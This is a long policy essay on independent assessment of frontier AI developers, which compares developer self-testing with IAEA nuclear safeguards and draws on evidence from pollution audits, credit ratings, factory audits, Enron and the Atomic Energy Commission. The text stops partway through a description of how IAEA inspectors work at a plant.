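# Independent assessment in AI governance: what the IAEA's nuclear safeguards can and cannot teach about checking frontier AI developers

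## What independent assessment means, and the two cases compared

Independent assessment means that whoever judges an activity does not depend on the people who carry it out. Courts apply this principle by barring people from judging their own cases, and financial auditing, aviation and nuclear energy each have some version of it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly work without it. Such a company chooses the tests for its new model, runs most of them, interprets the results, and then decides whether to release a product it has spent heavily to build.

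Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that self-assessment creates a structural conflict of interest, because the company that wants capability, speed and market position also judges whether its system is too risky to release. Safety staff then come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test, or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also argue that self-assessment can fail without bad faith, because people in close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and developers cannot foresee every way others will use or abuse what they built. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" in a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

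An outsider who has only a company's word cannot tell whether its report is honest. None of this proves that a given company's results are wrong. A developer knows its model better than anyone else does and may well report on it honestly.

### Who counts as a third party

The usual terms for types of assessment come from product testing. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international standard, distinguishes three kinds. In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the organisation that provides a product or other object assesses it. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the object, as a purchaser does. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object.

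Who controls the assessor matters more here than who employs them. If a company hires an outside consultant to do its internal audits on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party. They also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An assessor can have one without the other, like an honest employee who is under the company's control or an independent campaigner who made up her mind years ago.

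Writers on AI use the same words a little differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, counts evaluators under contract to the developer as second parties. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the same firm could be a first party or a third party, depending on who controls its work. From here on, "third party" means a party that is neither the developer nor its customer or business partner. A cloud company that tests a model before reselling it has good reason to look for faults, but it is not a third party because it shares in the sales.

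Some cases are still hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. A competitor is not a customer and usually not a partner, but each company was being assessed by the one it assessed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on earlier research into audits that were called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results. The label is therefore weak evidence of independence, and it helps to ask how the assessment was arranged.

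### Five questions about an assessor

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and data. That is a good definition but a hard one to check, since influence seldom leaves a record. Five narrower questions are easier to answer, often from a contract or a statute:

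- Who appoints the assessor? A company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues note that this freedom has caused recurring trouble in other industries, and they want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around.
- Who pays it? A fee that stays the same whatever the result removes only the crudest incentive, because the assessor may still expect the next contract to depend on this one. Elsewhere, rules on auditors typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that.
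- Who produces its evidence? An assessor that reads only the company's documents can find gaps and contradictions in them, but it cannot learn whether they are true. It gets further if it designs its own tests, and further again if it also runs them and can confirm that the model in front of it is the one the company deploys.
- Who controls publication? Developers have real secrets to protect, and some findings would help an attacker. A right to remove secrets can slide into a right to remove embarrassments, and readers of the published version cannot easily tell which has happened.
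- Who can end the work? Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the period it covers, but computing credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. They also cite research on academics who rely on industry infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access, though nobody has censored anything.

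The answers are matters of degree and do not add up to a score. Free choice of methods achieves little if the company can suppress the report, and an assessor with the right to publish may be reluctant to use it if it hopes to be given access again next year. The "external" audits described above fail on appointment and payment, and also on publication where the developer held a veto.

### Why independence is not enough

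An assessor can pass on all five questions and still be useless if it lacks expertise, access or legal power. These are separate from independence and from one another, so an assessor can have some of them without the others.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute is one example of this. Adan and colleagues describe its part in a 2025 joint exercise in which several national institutes tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. It is unclear from the record whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed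 the evaluation, but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind it, had partial independence at most.

Expertise is scarce for a different reason. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. People qualified for those roles have often worked for the developers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier experts hold shares in these companies. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, but admitting them freely would reintroduce the conflict of interest. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose any stake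 they have.

A company can base its statements on everything its staff can see, but readers have reason to doubt them. Outside assessors are more credible but see much less. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users, and only a select few had earlier or deeper access. More documents would not necessarily help. Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

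Legal power is the right to demand entry, records or answers and to penalise refusal. Without it, the assessor sees only what the company agrees to show. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Legal power does not replace independence either. A regulator with every statutory right can still be captured, meaning that it drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it assesses.

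### The IAEA and nuclear safeguards

The nuclear case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based agency that governments founded in 1957. Its inspections rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article 3, as the IAEA explains, requires each of those states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency.

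Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons or misuse nuclear facilities. They are easily confused with the agency's work on nuclear safety, which deals with accidents and radiation, and on physical security, which deals with theft and sabotage. *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (World Nuclear News, 2019) reports that safety and security share the aim of protecting people and the environment from hazards and threats that peaceful nuclear activities could create. Safeguards address the possibility that the government in charge of the material may itself misuse it, since even a safe, well-guarded reactor can supply a weapons programme.

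IAEA safeguards rely mainly on two kinds of agreement. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on the IAEA document INFCIRC/153, a state without nuclear weapons puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. The Additional Protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540, is an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to find activities the state has not declared.

The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state and compares it with the state's declaration, its own report on its nuclear programme. The agency then works out an approach for that state, carries out checks in the field and at headquarters, follows up inconsistencies, and draws a conclusion. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe the system as essentially one of verification, in which the agency checks whether a state is keeping undertakings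 it has already given. The declaration comes from the party under inspection, as a developer's test report does, but a binding agreement requires the state to make the declaration and accept the inspection that follows.

### How frontier developers assess themselves

Frontier developers have made most of their commitments in documents they wrote themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model, describes the model's behaviour, its risks and the tests behind those claims.

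According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, internal teams usually assess first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Third parties can support either stage "where appropriate", by checking the developer's reasoning, trying different methods, or adding expertise the developer lacks. This work is useful, but the developer decides when to call anyone in, and developers openly acknowledge this in their frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as providing for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

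According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only if it first decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. The reviewers gave OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations.

System cards do not make up for this. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice at the end of 2025, found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, that many left out details of method, and that developers sometimes did not name the evaluators. Without this information, a reader cannot begin to answer any of the five questions about such an assessment.

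Public rules also provide for self-assessment more often than independent assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions on evaluation, of which ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). Independent assessors tend to get involved at certification rather than during development.

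There is some evidence that outside assessment is useful. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes that test models before release have found safety problems, which developers then fixed. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems much like an employee's. Only Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement, according to Charnock and colleagues.

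### How the IAEA entered AI policy

The best-known source of the comparison is a developer, OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had already called for a similar agency at a US Senate hearing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). There were early doubts too, and Quartz recalled that North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors.

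The three founders proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, should answer to an international authority. Tracking the use of computing and energy might make this practical. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The founders thought the risks of the systems of 2023 were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so they were proposing inspection for systems that OpenAI had not yet built.

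The proposed authority would also do more than IAEA safeguards do. Its inspections and required audits would be fairly close to verification, but it would test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers could deploy a system, and set how securely they had to keep it. For nuclear plants, those tasks belong to safety and physical security, and national regulators issue the licenses, not IAEA safeguards inspectors. Much of what AI developers now test for, such as whether a model behaves in unintended ways or whether a thief could copy it, is also closer to safety and security than to safeguards. The safeguards question is whether the developer's account of its models is true and complete, and an assessor who takes that account on trust cannot answer it.

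## Evidence that assessors who depend on the assessed report differently

Accountants have argued about dependent assessors for longer than most professions, and much of their research starts from one definition. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

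audit quality = P(discovery) × P(reporting, given discovery)

An auditor needs skill, effort and access to find a problem. Independence affects whether the auditor then reports it, because an auditor who depends on the organization being assessed has more to lose by speaking up.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two factors trade off. A consultant who has worked with a company for years finds 80% of its serious faults but reports only half of those she finds, for fear of losing the contract. Her audit quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. An outsider without that fear reports 95% of the faults he finds, but he finds only 40% because the company shows him little. His audit quality is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, slightly lower than hers despite his independence. An assessor with her access and his independence would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Independence also adds more when the assessor is well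 informed. Raising the reporting rate from 50% to 95% adds 0.36 at her detection rate but only 0.18 at his.

A reader can use the same numbers to judge how far to trust a clean report. Suppose that 30 companies in 100 have a serious fault and that neither assessor raises false alarms. The consultant reports 12 of the 30, so 18 of her 88 clean reports, or about 20%, are wrong. The share is 21% for the outsider and about 9% for an assessor with full access and full freedom to report.

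The outsider and the consultant can have equal scores but make different kinds of error. The outsider misses faults that are hard to find, while the consultant probably does not report the faults her client most wants to hide, which may well be the worst ones. The formula also treats discovery and reporting as more separate than they are, since an auditor who does not intend to report a fault has little reason to look for it.

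### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and keep it for the rest, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

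The old system's rules were fairly strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which implies that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

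The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random draw put 233 of them under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced and measured 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
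- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of the other plants, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both sets of rules.

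Under the old rules, the auditors' readings differed greatly from the colleges'. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant complying.

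Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the drop. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

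About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

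In DeAngelo's terms, the Gujarat auditors' dependence on their clients seems to have damaged discovery as well as reporting, because there is no need to pay a laboratory for tests if auditor and client have already agreed what the report will say.

### Ratings before and after the borrower pays

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays the assessor. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. S&P charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970.

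Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P graded bonds lower than Moody's before the switch, and its grades then rose until the difference disappeared. If bonds had become safer in those years, both agencies should have raised their grades. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974.

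S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests that S&P was not just correcting grades that had been too harsh before 1974, since a general correction would be unlikely to affect only those bonds. The fact that S&P drew level with Moody's could not settle this alone, because it does not prove that Moody's had been too generous. The study still rests on one agency that switched once, on a date that was not random.

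Changing who pays an assessor may only change whom the assessor wants to please. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, whose customers are investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want risky, high-yielding bonds to carry good grades because regulators let them hold less capital against well-rated bonds. An investor-paid agency is therefore closer to a second party than a third party in the ISO/IEC sense. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, drew their fees from a pool that neither the plants nor any user of the reports controlled.

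The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008 and 2009, higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years. But that would also be true if an agency had ranked every bond correctly and graded all of them too generously. The S&P study is about overly generous grading, so the two findings are compatible.

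### Auditors who come back

Assessors can also come to depend on the people they assess by getting to know them. Large brands send auditors into their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified that a Pakistani factory met a respected standard, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

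Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, using the records of one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies. They compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the result, and adjusted for how many audits each factory had already had, because factories tend to fix problems over time. An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

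These are associations, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that it steered lenient auditors towards particular factories. But nobody rechecked the findings, and a returning auditor who recorded fewer violations may have left out trivial ones.

The payment effect here is also much smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the percentages are only roughly comparable because the outcomes differ and Gujarat changed more than payment. The gap is probably at least partly due to who receives the audits. Factory audits go to a brand that wants the truth because conditions in the factory could damage its reputation, whereas the regulator in Gujarat had so little faith in the audits that it hardly looked at them.

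Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that familiarity brings error, not only leniency about small things. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, so at least some investors had apparently noticed the favorable ratings.

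### How capture works

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how industries capture their regulators. The few companies in a regulated industry have a great deal at stake in each decision, while millions of members of the public each have only a little, so the companies find it easier to organise, lobby and reward their friends. Over time the regulator comes to serve them. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator needs information that only the industry has, its staff may hope to work in the industry one day, and companies' complaints reach politicians faster than anyone else's.

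Other explanations concern how assessors think. Drawing on earlier research, Short and colleagues write that people look for what experience has taught them to notice, so a returning auditor checks the same places again and misses new problems elsewhere. They also cite research suggesting that government inspectors tend to give companies the benefit of the doubt once they have an ongoing relationship. On this account, assessors who are familiar with a company find fewer problems as well as report fewer, and may sincerely believe they are being thorough.

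Researchers disagree about how far this can be reversed. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But audit firms in Gujarat reported more truthfully as soon as their incentives changed, so incentives seem to matter too. Random assignment also gave most plants an auditor they had not chosen, so the experiment probably broke up old ties at the same time as it improved incentives. It is still unknown whether an auditor who had been friends with a client for ten years would have responded the same way.

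Capture can affect the standard as well as the assessor. If an industry persuades its regulator to set a limit that the industry already meets, it does not need dishonest auditors. Duflo and colleagues considered whether this explained why so many readings fell just below the limit, and rejected the explanation because the colleges' own measurements did not cluster there.

### Enron and the rules that followed

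The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Andersen found at least some of the trouble at Enron, but it let Enron influence who would judge it. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off the account. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing.

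Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tackled several kinds of dependence separately:

- Consulting. Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients a list of other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit. This reduces the amount of money that an honest opinion can put at risk.
- Appointment. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and oversees its work, where previously managers often did so in practice.
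- Rotation. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of rotating whole firms, but Congress did not adopt this.
- Changing sides. A member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client.
- Inspection of auditors. A new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them.

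The company under audit still pays the auditor, and its directors still choose the auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. For AI, Brundage and colleagues ask for work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on developers, and for waiting periods when people move from auditors to developers or from developers to auditors.

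It is hard to judge how well the American rules have worked because the available measures conflict. PCAOB inspectors recently found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, which the board's chair called unacceptably high. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, reply that auditors' opinions are extraordinarily accurate, that serious misstatements seem to be getting rarer, and that market losses from audit failures are only about 0.025% of average market value each year.

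Both can be true because, as the accounting researcher Aobdia explains, the inspectors, who are experienced former auditors, check whether the audit team did its job, whatever the state of the client's accounts. An auditor can skip half the work and still be right if the accounts are sound. If only 5% of companies had serious misstatements, an auditor who approved every company's accounts without opening a file would be right 95% of the time, but her audit quality in DeAngelo's sense would be zero. Doxey and colleagues do not describe auditors of that kind, and their figures are a good reason not to treat every flawed procedure as a disaster. But an auditor's accuracy across all clients is weak evidence of how she behaves with the few who have something to hide. Estimates of the losses from failures also leave out misstatements that nobody has discovered yet.

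### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to make private auditors less dependent on their clients. The United States had already faced a related problem inside government. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe. Strict safety decisions could slow the growth the commission wanted.

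The AEC tried to manage this by separating its regulatory staff from its other staff in 1961, though both still answered to the same commissioners. Doubts peaked during long public hearings, which began in 1972, on whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Some experts from the AEC's own laboratories and staff turned out to have reservations about its position. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 then abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

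The split combined expertise with independence better than a fresh start would have, because the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and brought their knowledge with them. But they also brought their habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which suggests that staff sympathies change more slowly than an agency's legal duties.

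The NRC also shows that an assessor can be paid by the companies it assesses without depending on them. Congress has for decades required it to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Those companies have much less leverage over the NRC than Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, because they cannot switch regulators and do not set the fees. Control over the money matters at least as much as its source, and this also applies to the IAEA, which its member states fund.

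### Two replies: reputation and inside knowledge

Defenders of client-paid assessment often say that an assessor's business depends entirely on its reputation. DeAngelo similarly argued that a large auditor with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than a small one, so it should be less willing to lie for any single client. There is evidence that large audit firms do better work on average, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation probably gives better incentives in concentrated markets than it did in Gujarat.

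Andersen, however, was one of the largest auditors, and its reputation did not stop it. Reputation keeps an assessor accurate only if the people who choose the assessor value accuracy and mistakes eventually come to light. When the assessed company chooses the assessor, a reputation for leniency can also be profitable, and auditors in Gujarat had good reason to build one.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper, found that even in this poor market some auditors performed well and appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. Plants that hired them also incurred fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that good auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention. If so, reputation kept honest auditors in business without making the rest of the market honest, and part of its value came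 from protecting clients.

The other common reply is that outsiders know too little to judge, and that keeping assessors at a distance makes this worse. In the formula, such measures can reduce discovery by more than they improve reporting. The factory study supports the premise. Audit teams recorded more violations when their members had more training, and seven extra courses for a team's best-trained member were associated with about one more violation per audit. That difference is larger than the one between audits paid for by the supplier and audits paid for by the brand.

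But the reply combines two kinds of experience that the same study separates. Auditors recorded more violations the longer they had worked in the auditing company, though each further year added less, and they recorded fewer if they had earlier experience of the particular factory. This is a reason to keep experienced auditors but rotate them among factories. However, it takes time to learn a complicated organisation, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments of several years for that reason. Rotation would be harder still at a company with unusual technology and few qualified outsiders.

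### Which remedies have causal evidence

Most of these remedies rest on plausible reasoning and historical cases. Only the Gujarat package has a randomised trial behind it.

| Remedy | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and accuracy pay together | Gujarat experiment | Causal, for the package as a whole |
| Accuracy pay alone | Change over time within the Gujarat experiment | Suggestive, since all treated auditors got it at once |
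| Ending payment by the assessed | S&P's switch in the opposite direction; factory audits | Fairly good for ratings, an association for factories |
| Changing the individual assessor | Factory audits; length of rating relationships | Associations |
| Limits on consulting, inspection of auditors | Reforms after Enron | No comparison group in the cases above |
| Separating promoter from regulator | Atomic Energy Commission | A single historical case |

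Duflo and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced the parts together and had too few plants to test them separately. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If auditors receive higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money. If their work is checked but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements. A government that copied only the central pool, because it was the easiest part to arrange, could not count on the same results.

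The data do contain some hints about the effects of individual parts. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-measured at an untreated plant also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. Rotation alone seems less effective, since Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years and auditors still misreported on a large scale.

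The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

A more basic limit is that re-measurement only works for things that can be measured. A second team with the same equipment can measure the concentration of a pollutant in a pipe again ten days later. Paying assessors for accuracy is much harder when they are judging whether a company's safety argument is sound, because two competent and honest assessors may disagree and there is no measurement to settle the disagreement.

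## How the IAEA checks the nuclear material a state declares

A second team can readily repeat measurements of nuclear material. It can weigh uranium and plutonium, analyse their chemical composition, and often detect their radiation through the wall of a container. Two honest laboratories that analyse the same sample should get nearly the same result.

The state itself draws up the accounts that the IAEA checks. The agency's rules for states without nuclear weapons come from its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up a system to account for and control all its material under safeguards, and the agency to verify that system's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations". An IAEA article on the committee that drafted these rules in 1970 describes the basic idea as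 a national organisation in each state that would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards.

This arrangement saves effort because the agency does not need its own bookkeepers at every plant. It also gives inspectors a written figure to check for every container, and one container that does not match its figure is enough to raise a question.

### The account, from the plant to Vienna

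The accounting starts when material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it leaves out mines and ore processing. From then on, the plant operator tracks it in material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and, when necessary, everything inside. If a step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around that step.

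For each area, the operator records every batch of material and every change in the stock, along with instrument calibrations and the measurements used to determine the quantities. It must keep these records for at least five years. Its measurement system must follow the latest international standards or be equally good. Typically once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating all the material present.

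The state authority uses these records to prepare reports for the IAEA. It must report changes in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical inventory. If it believes that more than an agreed amount may have gone missing, it must send a special report without delay.

The agency can start checking before it sends inspectors. It matches each reported shipment with the report of whoever received it, at home or abroad. If the sender of a drum of uranium oxide reports 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference. To hide material in a transfer between countries, a state would therefore have to either get the other state to file a matching false report or keep the gap small enough to pass for measurement error.

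Operators report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. If that authority is really separate from the plant, it can provide an outside check before an inspector arrives. INFCIRC/153 lists the operators' functional independence from the state's accounting system among the factors that help determine how often inspectors visit. But even a strict national authority belongs to the government under inspection, so it cannot take the IAEA's place.

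### How much material matters, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". Under the last phrase, it is enough that material has left peaceful use and nobody can show where it went, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone meant to build one.

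The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

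The agency judges what "timely" should mean by estimating how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
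| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the facilities it needs and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

Detection time is how long the IAEA has to notice a diversion, and it determines how often inspectors need to check the material. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Other materials have longer conversion times, so detection can take up to about three months for spent fuel and up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

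One month is longer than the 7 to 10 days in the table for uranium that is already metal, so a fully prepared state could finish its metal parts before the next scheduled check. The goal is a compromise between how fast a state could divert material and how many visits inspectors can make, and it does not guarantee a warning before a state has a weapon.

### What inspectors do at a plant

The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice at most other facilities. However, it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. On routine visits, inspectors can see the plant's records but can go only to agreed "strategic points". The state may send someone to accompany them, provided that this does not slow them down.

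INFCIRC/153 also limits the amount of inspection. For large plutonium plants, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year could receive up to about 2,680 person-days of routine inspection, or roughly seven inspectors every day of the year. The maximum only doubles when a plant is four times as large. The yearly allowance for a reactor is 50 person-days.

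The inspectors first compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the plant's accounts with its operating logs. A reactor's logs, for example, show how much heat it produced, and from this the inspectors can work out how much uranium it should have used up and how much plutonium it should have made. They then calculate how much material should be in each area.

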